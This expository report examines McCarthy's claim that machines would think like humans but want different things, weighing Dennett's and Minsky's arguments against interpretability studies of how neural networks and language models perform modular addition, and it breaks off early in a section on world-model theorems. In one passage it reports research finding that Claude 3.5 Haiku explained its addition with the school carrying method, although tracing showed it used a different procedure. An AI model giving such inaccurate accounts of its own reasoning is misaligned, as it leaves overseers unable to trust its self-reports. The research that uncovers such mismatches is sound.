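# Would intelligent machines think like humans but want different things? McCarthy's claim about intellectual and motivational structure

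## McCarthy's claim and the terms needed to test it

John McCarthy expected an artificial or extraterrestrial intelligence to think much as humans do, but saw little reason to expect it to want the same things. McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and later ran Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory.

McCarthy (1979) made the claim in a footnote to *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, a paper mostly about when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes, knows or wants something. (He thought it could be legitimate even to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, too hot or OK.) In the footnote, note 4, he wrote that the intellectual problems humans face substantially determine the structure of the human intellect, so a Martian or a machine will need similar structures to solve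 similar problems. Human motivation, however, seemed to him to have many accidental features, which Martians might lack and which "we would not be inclined to program into machines". He added that this was not the place to present arguments for the view.

The footnote is attached to a sentence about love and hate in the paper's introduction. McCarthy wrote that intelligent behaviour will not require either, though programmers could probably produce them if they wanted to, because common-sense notions of love and hate translate readily into programs and data structures. His claim is therefore about what intelligence requires, and it does not rule out a machine that loves. He took a similar view of morality, writing that a machine might reach arbitrarily high intelligence, in the narrow sense of "problem-solving ability", without the beliefs about other people's welfare that moral judgement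 presupposes.

In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) complained that the Stanford memo of March 1979 was a garbled version, because his secretary had printed the wrong file. The notes relevant here were not affected, since they read the same in a draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) filed that April.

McCarthy did not define the two "structures" in his footnote, so this report defines them here. Intellectual structure means the representations and procedures a system uses to model its situation and solve problems. McCarthy's examples in *Defining intelligence* (1983) include searching through possible moves, matching patterns, learning from experience and drawing logical inferences. Motivational structure means what a system wants or avoids, and how competing wants determine what it does. An accidental feature is one that comes from a system's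 particular history and is not needed to solve the system's problems.

### The arguments McCarthy had already sketched

McCarthy had argued for this view in outline eight years earlier, in *Possible Forms of Intelligence* (1971), a manuscript about what humans might expect of other civilisations. Ponnamperuma and Cameron (1974) later printed it in *Interstellar Communication* with other lectures from a series at NASA's Ames Research Center. Its central idea is that the nature of a problem largely determines the steps needed to solve it. Anyone who wants to play chess well, whether human, machine or Martian, must search through possible moves and break a position into parts. Likewise, the problem largely determines the steps for anyone who wants to discover physics by experiment.

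McCarthy's best example is a shortcut called alpha-beta. Suppose a chess program has found that move A leads, at worst, to an even game. It then finds that the opponent can win a knight by one reply to move B. It can drop B without looking at the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A. With 35 legal moves at every turn, a search six moves deep ends in about 1.8 billion positions. Alpha-beta needs to look at only about 86,000 of them if it takes the moves in the best order, and it picks an equally good move. Human players prune in this way without noticing, and the first programmers left it out. McCarthy concluded that an intellectual mechanism "may be compulsory for the problems", and said he could not imagine an effective general game player without alpha-beta.

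In the same manuscript, McCarthy separates mechanisms that researchers discover in human behaviour, such as alpha-beta, from those they invent, which have no obvious human or animal counterpart. His example of an invention is storing data so that a program can compute an item's location from the item itself. McCarthy therefore knew in 1971 that machines could already solve some problems in ways humans do not.

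The manuscript allows more variety in motives. McCarthy wrote that most programs have none and just run, while some treat certain expressions in memory as goals, compare the present situation with them and generate subgoals. Humans change their goals outright, have no single main goal that they live to optimise, and sometimes want a goal more than anything else. He also imagined a very intelligent being motivated like a dog, which eats when hungry, drinks when thirsty and otherwise lies down. Such a being would solve problems as they came and do little in between. Another might live for curiosity, and another might want to convert as much of the universe as possible into its own substance. All of these motivational structures seemed stable to him, though he found it harder to see which of them could have evolved.

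In *Notes on Intelligence in the Universe* (1977), McCarthy wrote that alien intelligence will be like human intelligence "in its qualitative features", because similar problems demand similar methods. He added that alien motivation may be vastly different, because human motivation has many features unrelated to human survival in a technological culture. This standard is looser than the one in the footnote. A drive that kept people alive in small hunting bands but is useless to them in cities counts as dispensable by the 1977 wording, though it may not be an *accident*, since it once solved a problem.

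### What McCarthy found in Dennett

The footnote cites one supporting source, *Intentional Systems* (1971), in which Dennett asks when it is useful to predict a thing's behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. His first case is a chess computer too complicated for anyone to predict from its wiring or its program. Its opponent does best to assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are, and will make the most rational move. Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this way an intentional system.

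He then asks the reader to imagine things on a distant planet that move about, multiply and decay but are otherwise as unlike humans as one pleases. If they evolved by natural selection, they will mostly respond to their surroundings in ways that help them survive and propagate. An observer can work out what threatens and sustains them, infer which goals would serve those needs and which information would be useful, and ascribe beliefs and desires to them accordingly. The observer needs only the categories of rationality, perception and action, and doesn't have to assume that the creatures share human inclinations, hopes or pleasures, or even that they eat or sleep.

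Dennett adds that the observer can say two things about what these alien minds contain. Because the creatures are rational, they share the human belief in logical truths. Also, "we cannot suppose that they normally desire their own destruction". This second claim is about motives, so it fits poorly with a clean split between a shared intellect and motives that vary freely. Dennett can make it because his whole procedure relies on natural selection, and a lineage of creatures that wanted to die would not have survived. A newly built machine has no such history, so the argument gives no direct reason to expect it to lack that desire.

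The passage supports McCarthy less than "similar views" suggests. Dennett was describing a strategy for prediction, and he says plainly that it does not depend on whether the system really has beliefs. The shared logic also comes from the strategy, because an observer who does not assume that a creature believes what follows from its other beliefs cannot rule out that it will do something utterly stupid, and so cannot predict anything. That tells us little about what is inside the creature. McCarthy's claim is about inner structure, so it needs evidence that Dennett was not offering. McCarthy saw this gap himself. Elsewhere in the 1979 paper, he objects that the chess programs Dennett discussed have more limited mental structures than Dennett seemed to allow, with beliefs about particular positions and almost none about chess in general. He also distinguishes believing the laws of logic from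 merely using them.

Dennett and McCarthy also differed over whether one can ascribe beliefs to a system without ascribing desires. Dennett held that the two ascriptions depend on each other, because what a creature's behaviour shows about its beliefs depends on what it wants, and vice versa. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), McCarthy replied that he was not entirely convinced that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, and guessed that much more partial structures would be enough. If Dennett is right, it is hard to hold a system's intellect fixed while varying its motives, because one cannot say what it believes without saying what it wants.

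### Four claims in one footnote

Note 4 runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. The problems humans face shape the human intellect.
2. Minds of separate origin therefore converge on similar intellectual structures.
3. Human motives are partly accidental.
4. Builders of machines need not give them those motives.

In biology, convergence means that unrelated species evolve very similar features in response to the same opportunity. McCarthy used the term in the abstract of a late talk, *Convergent evolution of our own and extra-terrestrial intelligence* (2009), where he still thought that human and alien intelligence had probably converged considerably.

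In the footnote, only the word "thus" connects shaping to convergence, and the inference needs another premise. A problem can shape all its solutions and still allow many of them. Programs that sort a list of names all solve the same problem, for example, but they do it in many quite different ways. Convergence follows only if good solutions are few, or if whatever is looking for them tends to find the same ones first. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, argued for something like this in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, where he held that human problem-solving schemes are less arbitrary than they seem.

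The step also assumes that the machine faces *similar* problems. McCarthy comes closest to supplying the missing argument in his comments on Dennett, where he wrote that intentional systems have to be the way they are, or they would not achieve their goals with the information and computing power available to them. On this reading, a problem includes the limits under which someone must solve it. A machine that remembers every game it has played faces a different problem in chess from a person who remembers a few hundred, even though the rules are the same.

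A system may also resemble humans because it learned from them, a cause McCarthy did not consider in the footnote. If a program picks up human habits of thought from human writing, the resemblance is not evidence that the problem required those habits. Systems of separate origin are therefore much better evidence.

Either of the two claims about motives could also hold without the other. Hunger is hardly an accident in animals, since those that never want to eat leave no descendants, but a chess program works without it. Conversely, a motive might be a pure accident of human history and still appear in machines if the method of building them happens to carry it over. McCarthy wrote about what "we" would be inclined to program, and he later argued explicitly for leaving humanlike emotions out of robots. In both cases he assumed that the builders decide what motives a machine has.

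### The tension with note 9

Five notes later, in a thought experiment about Life, McCarthy seems to take back part of his claim. Life is a mathematical game by John Conway, played on an endless grid of cells that are each on or off. An off cell turns on when exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. An on cell stays on when two or three of its neighbours are on. Otherwise, the cell turns off or stays off. Despite these simple rules, some patterns of cells work as computers that can run any program and build copies of themselves.

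McCarthy imagined many such patterns, which he called Life robots, competing and cooperating on one grid. Unlike humans, each robot can know the complete physics of its world and even its initial state. It still cannot predict the future by simulating it, because the simulation is part of the world and runs more slowly than the world does. There is no general shortcut either, because a robot that had one could predict its own next move and then make a different one. McCarthy concluded that a successful robot will need programs that attribute beliefs and purposes to other robots and predict that they will do what they believe will achieve their goals. He inferred that any system that solves such problems must have much of the mental structure humans have, so that structure is not an accident of evolution or even of physics.

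McCarthy admitted that he had no idea how to prove this, and his argument has a gap. It shows that a robot cannot predict its rivals exactly, so it must use a method that takes less computation. The robot could credit its rivals with beliefs, but it could also memorise what they usually did in similar positions, and nothing in the example rules that out.

In note 9, which belongs to the same passage, McCarthy wrote that neurons are universal computing elements, meaning that networks of them can carry out any computation, so basic neurophysiology is compatible with any mental structure. To learn which structure humans have, he argued, we must do psychological experiments or examine the brain. We cannot infer it "merely from the fact that the brain is capable of certain problem solving performance". In another note he made a similar concession about machines, writing that the mental qualities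 a programmer builds in are only one of many ways to get the desired behaviour.

So the problems substantially determine the structure, yet nobody can infer the structure from the problems. These claims don't quite contradict each other, because "substantially" could mean that a problem forces some features on every solver and leaves others open. But the footnote doesn't specify which features are forced, which makes the claim very hard to test. Any likeness between two minds could count as support, and any difference could be attributed to the features left open.

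### Similar at which level?

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his 1982 book *Vision*, drew a distinction that makes the claim more definite. He held that one can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The top level is what the system computes and why. The middle level is the procedure, including how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. One machine may add using decimal digits, carrying from right to left, and another may use binary digits. Either may be made of metal wheels or transistors.

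Alpha-beta shows that two programs can have a "similar structure" at one level and not at the next. A program that examines every line of play and one that prunes with alpha-beta both find the move that is best against best replies, but their procedures differ, and the one that prunes is thousands of times faster. McCarthy was making a claim about procedure when he called alpha-beta "compulsory", and on this example he turned out to be wrong. AlphaZero, a program by the Google laboratory DeepMind, does not use alpha-beta, but it beat one of the strongest chess engines in 2017 and also reached superhuman play in Go and the Japanese game shogi. It samples promising lines of play and uses a neural network to evaluate the positions. It still looks ahead and weighs the opponent's replies, so it fits the more general description in McCarthy's manuscript, that good play takes search.

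Distinguishing these levels also answers most of the objection in note 9. Universality shows that a system's material does not determine the procedure it uses, but it leaves open how far the *problem* determines that procedure when time and information are limited. Convergence at the top level is close to trivial, because two systems that solve the same problem compute much the same thing by definition. At the bottom level, brains and silicon chips plainly do not converge. McCarthy's claim is therefore most substantive at the middle level, that of procedures.

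### Networks, agents and rewards

McCarthy pictured machines whose programmers wrote the procedures by hand, but most of the artificial systems that now bear on his claim are neural networks, whose procedures nobody writes. A neural network is a program made up of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. A layer turns its input *x* into *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* holds the constants and *f* is the curve.

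Training sets the weights, which usually start at random values. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output differs from what the trainers want, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the network may recognise faces or play chess, and its makers may have little idea how it does so. They can, however, record *h*, the activity of a layer, for any input they choose. That activity is a representation, an internal state by which a system encodes something. Researchers can compare the representations of two networks, or of a network and a brain, which gives them some access to Marr's middle level.

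An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed and, if its goals vary, on its current goal. A chess program's policy takes in a position and returns a move. A reward function formally specifies how good each state or outcome is for the agent, for instance +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An opponent sees only the moves the policy produces. Two programs could make the same move in every position but represent the board in entirely different ways, which restates the point of note 9 in modern terms.

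On paper, these definitions clearly separate intellect from motive. Reversing the signs of the reward changes the task to losing at chess, but the rules and the need to predict the opponent's moves stay the same. The separation is harder to find inside a trained network. In the programs McCarthy described in 1971, a goal was an expression in memory that a programmer could find and rewrite. A reward function is usually part of the training process instead. It scores the agent from outside, and the trained network need not contain a copy of it. Any preferences the network has learned are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of the world, and its builders wrote neither by hand.

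## Why simple searches find the same ideas: Minsky's argument, tested on arithmetic

McCarthy's step from shared problems to shared structures lacks a premise, which Marvin Minsky tried to supply. His article, *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, appeared in 1985 in a book about extraterrestrials and in the computing magazine *Byte*. He concluded that humans and aliens could converse because they would think in similar ways, "provided they are motivated to cooperate". Like McCarthy, then, he did not expect a shared intellect to guarantee shared motives. He gave two arguments for similar thinking, which he called economics and sparseness.

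### Economics: why a mind would need things, causes and goals

Every problem solver has limited space, time and materials. Minsky held that animals can evolve powerful ways of coping with these limits only if they can represent their situation and manipulate the representations. He thought a problem solver needs the idea of a thing to manage space and what fills it, and the idea of a goal to manage time, including time spent thinking. Causes matter because knowledge is useful only when it connects something predictable in the world with an action the problem solver can take.

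Minsky's best supporting argument answers an imagined critic who suggests that aliens might take in everything at once, without breaking it into parts. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 subsets of features that might matter, about a quadrillion. A creature that stored whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it grouped features into objects that recur, it could apply what it had already learned. Minsky added that working with parts lets an animal reuse the same brain machinery on one piece of a problem at a time, which matters because every piece of brain needs nourishment.

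The counting shows that a mind must summarise, but not that the summary must consist of objects, causes and goals. Minsky more or less conceded this. His model of intelligent problem solving was the General Problem Solver, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's theory from the late 1950s, in which a solver makes progress by replacing each difficulty with smaller ones. He saw no way to prove that every intelligent being must work like this, and relied on nobody having found another idea of comparable power.

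Minsky's economics argument also implies that a mind will have goals, but it doesn't determine which ones. His list of essential ingredients comes close to specifying a motive when it includes self-awareness "to provide for the problem-solver's own welfare", but he did not argue for that item separately.

### Sparseness: the search through small machines

Aliens could still think very differently from humans if many different sets of concepts were equally economical. Minsky's sparseness argument is meant to rule this out. He argues that when two fairly simple processes produce similar results, those results will usually be identical, because there are too few simple processes for similar but different results to be common.

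Minsky based this on an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They set out to list all possible computer programs in order of size, writing each one as a Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each state and symbol, a table of rules gives what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

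The first few thousand machines showed only a few kinds of behaviour. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one, again and again. Minsky called these counting machines A-machines and saw them as the seeds of arithmetic. He supposed that B-machines, which do something similar to counting but not identical, must eventually appear. But he judged that even the simplest B-machine would be so much more complicated that a brain would be unlikely to find one before it had found many A-machines.

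It is easy to work out how fast the list grows. Under a common convention with two symbols and *n* working states, the table has 2*n* entries. Each entry chooses one of two symbols to write, one of two directions, and one of *n* + 1 next states, counting "stop" as a state. That makes 4(*n* + 1) choices per entry and (4(*n* + 1))^(2*n*) machines in all:

- 64 machines with one state
- 20,736 with two states
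- 16,777,216 with three states

Minsky did not give the details of his format, but if it was close to this one, the first few thousand machines did not even include every two-state machine.

The same convention shows why so many machines behave alike. Take a two-state machine that never leaves its starting state except to stop. The two entries for its other state are never used, so they can take any of 12 × 12 = 144 values without changing what the machine does. Each of the 64 one-state machines therefore reappears 144 times among the two-state machines, making up 9,216 of the 20,736, or 44 per cent. A search through programs keeps finding the simplest behaviours because so many larger programs repeat them.

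This supports Minsky's view that simple behaviours are common, but supports his view of arithmetic less strongly, because lengthening a string forever is counting, which is only the beginning of arithmetic. His sample also contained no B-machines, so we can't tell from it how complicated they are.

### How rigid is arithmetic?

Minsky had a second reason for thinking that no other system closely resembles arithmetic. As a schoolboy he had tried to invent numbers with three signs instead of two, but every multiplication table he made either went wrong or lost its signs altogether. In the article he invites the reader to leave the number 4 out of arithmetic. Two plus two must then equal something else, say 5. That makes 5 even, so 7 and 9 must be even too. Once everything is consistent again, only the names of the numbers have changed.

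He also tried making two numbers equal, for example 139 and 145. Since they differ by 6, it follows that 6 equals 0, and 4 plus 5 equals 3. This is modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after a fixed total, the modulus. Minsky called such systems useless for keeping track of real things, but people use modular arithmetic whenever they work out that six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. His thesis, as he worded it, was that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or unthinkably complicated. Modular arithmetic is a counterexample, because it resembles ordinary arithmetic, differs from it, and is about as simple.

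Part of the thesis still holds. There are systems close to ordinary arithmetic, but each is just as rigid. Once 6 equals 0, for example, every other sum in the system is fixed, and none can be changed on its own.

### Simple for which machine?

Ray Solomonoff, an American researcher, had put a similar idea into mathematical form in the early 1960s. His measure, algorithmic probability, starts with a computer that can run any program. Feed it random bits as its program, one coin flip at a time. The algorithmic probability of an output *x* is the chance that the computer produces *x*:

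*P*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum runs over all programs *p* that output *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so the shortest programs contribute most. If counting took 20 bits and the simplest B-machine took 50, a random program would be roughly a billion times as likely to count as to be that B-machine.

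These lengths depend on the computer, which is the argument's weak point. Someone could build a computer with a special instruction for the B-machine, and on that computer the B-machine would be the short program. A theorem limits how much the choice of computer matters. For any two such computers, the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a constant, which is the same for every output and is roughly the length of the program that makes one computer imitate the other. The constant hardly matters for an output that takes a million bits to describe, but counting might take only 20, and the constant can easily be larger than that. The theorem therefore helps least with the simple ideas Minsky cared about.

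The argument applies to aliens only if roughly the same basic operations are easy for their brains. Minsky could reply that all brains have to work with the same physics, which probably makes some operations easy everywhere. The convergence would then come partly from physics, and not only from what he called the "computational geography" of possible processes. He recognised a version of this difficulty, warning that introspection is a poor guide to what is simple. Standing on two feet feels easy to humans only because they have complicated brain machinery for it.

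Minsky also called his arguments "very weak" at the outset and said he would pretend, for brevity, that things were clearer than they are. He thought the arguments might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. He thought humans might be unable to sympathise with what more advanced beings consider important. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways.

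### Adding on a circle: the clock method

Neural networks allow a better test than a list of tiny Turing machines, because researchers can train many of them on arithmetic and then examine what each has learned. They most often use modular addition, the system Minsky dismissed. The network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, as arbitrary labels that don't show, for example, that 7 comes after 6. It must give the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by a modulus *n*.

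In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did this. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, recount the method, which later became known as the clock:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*f*/*n*, and the network stores it as the pair (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). The whole number *f* is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to *n* − 1 wind round the circle.
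2. It adds the angles by multiplying and combining these values, since cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*. A matching formula gives the sine.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

A twelve-hour clock shows why one frequency is not enough. With *f* = 1, the correct hour scores 1 and the hours on either side score 0.87, so a little noise could make a wrong hour score highest. With *f* = 5, the neighbouring hours land almost opposite the correct one and score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct hour and no more than 1 for any wrong hour. The transformers that Nanda's team studied used between three and eight frequencies.

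Nobody programmed this compact piece of trigonometry; a search that began from random weights found it. But this was only one kind of network, and others soon turned out to work differently, so the result supports Minsky less strongly than it first appears to.

### The pizza method

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), described another way to solve the same task. The network starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

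Take eight o'clock and six o'clock, at 240° and 180°. Their average lies in the direction of 210°, which is half of 420°, the sum of the two angles. Doubling the direction gives 420°, the same as 60°, or two o'clock. The general formula, as given in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), is that the average equals cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) times the point at angle *w*(*a* + *b*)/2. After the doubling, an answer *c* scores

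|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor makes the pizza method unreliable for some pairs of numbers. Two o'clock and eight o'clock are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The network must then use other frequencies. With *f* = 2, for instance, both hours are at the same point, which narrows the answer to four or ten.

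The pizza method suits a network because it needs only absolute values, while the clock method has to multiply its inputs. A common type of network unit outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, and two such units together can compute an absolute value. Multiplication is simple on paper but awkward for a network, which is an example of the dependence on the reference machine that weakens Minsky's argument. According to McCracken and colleagues, Zhong's team found both methods in one network.

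### One scheme behind both?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the disagreement comes from examining the networks in too much detail. They trained transformers and simpler networks, with one to four layers and many different settings, and found that all of them fit a common scheme resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

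In the networks, each frequency supplies a clue of this kind, though usually an approximate one. The units tuned to a frequency respond most strongly to certain answers and more weakly to answers near them on that frequency's circle. The clues identify the sum only in combination, because the correct answer is the one that fits them all. The networks tended to use frequencies that give exact remainders when the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, and used approximate ones when the modulus was prime.

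The scheme also predicts how many clues a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network picks *m* frequencies at random, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With an even chance (ρ = 0.5) and a modest margin (δ = 0.1), four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and eight are enough for one a hundred times larger. In most of the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The exception was single-layer networks that received the numbers as raw labels, without a learned code for them, which used about *n*/2 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

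In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) went further and argued that the clock and the pizza are the same method in practice. They took trained examples of both from Zhong's published collection and plotted the activity of the first layer after the two numbers are combined. Both showed a flat disc, the shape produced by averaging two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave much the same result, and the team concluded that the pure clock is possible but does not arise naturally.

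The exception was a design in which the network received the codes for *a* and *b* side by side instead of adding them first. Its activity formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the torus and the disc as one family because the disc is a flattened version of the torus. That seems reasonable, but whether two networks belong to one family depends on how broadly the family is defined, and a broad enough family can include networks that store and combine the numbers differently.

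### Does training have to find it?

Minsky's claim is about what a search will find, so showing that a neat solution exists isn't enough to support it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that waves of a given frequency can represent modular addition, but that this doesn't mean training must discover them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how training usually gets there. In their main experiment, they trained a network with 512 hidden units on addition modulo 23. Every unit ended up with a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 possible frequencies. Each unit's random starting weights contain a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts out strongest, and with its input and output waves most nearly in step, grows exponentially faster than the rest and comes to dominate the unit. Each unit's signal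 is noisy, but the noise cancels across the whole network.

This is a small example of an accidental feature inside an intellectual structure. The task and the training method lead each unit to specialise in one frequency, but the random starting weights determine which one.

Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proved that a network with only one unit may never settle on a single frequency during training. From some starting points the unit switches off permanently, with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. From others it memorises one entry of the addition table. A single unit can't solve the task anyway, so the result is weak evidence about larger networks, but it rules out a general law that training always favours a single frequency.

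Larger networks also often begin by memorising. When researchers withhold part of the addition table, a network may memorise the rest and fail on new sums for a long time, then suddenly improve, a pattern known as grokking. In He and colleagues' account, the change depends partly on weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the weights during training. Weight decay removes what the network used for memorising and leaves the few frequencies that work for every sum. So the search may find a lookup table first and replace it with the general idea under pressure to economise, which suggests that the sparseness argument needs support from Minsky's economics argument.

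### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98 per cent.

All three store a number as a kind of helix. One part of the code grows steadily with the number, while other parts go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 circle gives the last digit, and the period-2 circle separates odd from even. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, some components in the middle of the network copy the codes for *a* and *b* to the position where the answer will appear. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer.

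To check that the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum, inserted the fitted helix for a number from another sum, and measured how far the output moved towards the other answer. Inserting the helix worked nearly as well as inserting the model's full internal state. They call the model's method of addition a clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they suppose that it uses the trigonometric formula. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

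In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, looking up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

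When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced that exchange too and found the same two paths. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning its explanation by imitating human explanations in its training text, while its procedure came from being trained to predict the next word correctly.

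Both methods use a memorised table for single digits. A pupil then works from right to left and carries, whereas the model uses its rough estimate instead of carrying. The model also uses its table when the text contains no written sum. For example, the feature for "6 plus 9" becomes active in a list of references when the model has to add 36 to 1959 to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

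Lindsey and colleagues' findings call for some caution because they traced a simplified copy of the model, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the division into rough size and exact remainder fits the helix well. *Close enough?* (2026) reports a similar division from a 2024 study, in which some parts of a language model approximated the size of an answer and others handled remainders.

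### Shared methods or shared schoolbooks?

The agreement among language models is weaker evidence for Minsky than it looks, because the models learned from human writing, which uses base 10. Nothing about addition favours base 10, and humans probably use it because they have ten fingers.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, tested how much of the pattern comes from the text. They found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they examined, including old-fashioned ones that only record which words occur together. The same periods appear even without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so we can conclude very little from the periods alone.

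A more demanding test checks whether a simple linear classifier can read a number's remainder from the model's code for it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance after training on the same text, although its code showed the period of 10 even more strongly. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's code still had the periods, but the classifier fell to chance. So useful number codes depended on the network's design and on how numbers appear in context, as well as on the training method.

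What a system already knows also affects which method it uses. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't go round a circle as the small networks do, even though the question is modular addition with a modulus of 12 and the model stores the months in a circle. The researchers confirmed this by inserting the internal result of "6 + 8" into an unrelated question about months, which made the model answer February. A group of just 28 units does the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

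A small network that starts from nothing can easily add months by going round a circle, but a model that already has a good adding mechanism can more easily use that and correct the result afterwards. This is the reference-machine problem again, now in a trained network. Which solution is simplest depends on what the system can already do, so two minds with different histories may settle on different procedures for the same problem.

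### Where Minsky's thesis holds

The thesis holds up best at the highest of Marr's levels, which describes what a system computes. Small networks that learn modular addition properly all compute the same function, however they work inside. GPT-J's errors also fit the thesis. It gets about a fifth of its two-digit sums wrong, so it computes something similar but not identical to addition. That makes it a B-machine, and with six billion weights it is as complicated as Minsky said such a machine would have to be. He was wrong only in supposing that searches would rarely find one.

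At the middle level, that of procedures, the evidence supports a weaker claim. Networks repeatedly store numbers on circles and combine several partial clues into one answer. McCracken and colleagues place their shared scheme at Marr's computational level, but it seems to belong between that level and the procedural one, since it is more specific than "add the numbers" but less specific than a full procedure. Human decimal notation is also periodic, as Kantamneni and Tegmark point out, with the last digit repeating every ten and the one before it every hundred. But a person who carries the 1, a small network that averages points on a circle, and Claude with its two parallel paths follow different steps.

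The similarity among the networks is also weaker evidence than it appears, because they are built from similar units and trained by similar methods, and the language models were trained on much the same text. Arithmetic may not be the fairest test of McCarthy's claim either. The contravariance principle holds that harder tasks have fewer and more similar solutions, so we should expect procedures to vary most on a task as easy as addition.

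## What a competent agent must represent: theorems about world models

Minsky argued from what a search is likely to find, so his conclusion depends on how the search works. Another argument from shared problems to shared structure would avoid this dependence by showing that no agent, whatever it is made of and however it learned, can do well at a wide enough range of tasks without certain information about its surroundings. Since 2025 several researchers have proved theorems of this kind. These theorems come fairly close to the proof that McCarthy, writing about his Life robots, had no idea how to give.

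A world model is internal information sufficient to predict what would follow from different actions. It lets an agent compare actions before taking any of them, but it is less obvious that an agent needs one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine can behave intelligently by responding directly to what it senses.

### The good regulator theorem

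The best-known early attempt to show that models are necessary came from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, such as an airport's control tower, which keep outcomes steady despite disturbances. The rest of the system produces an event *s*, the regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine the outcome. They counted a regulator as successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how widely the outcomes scatter, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time.

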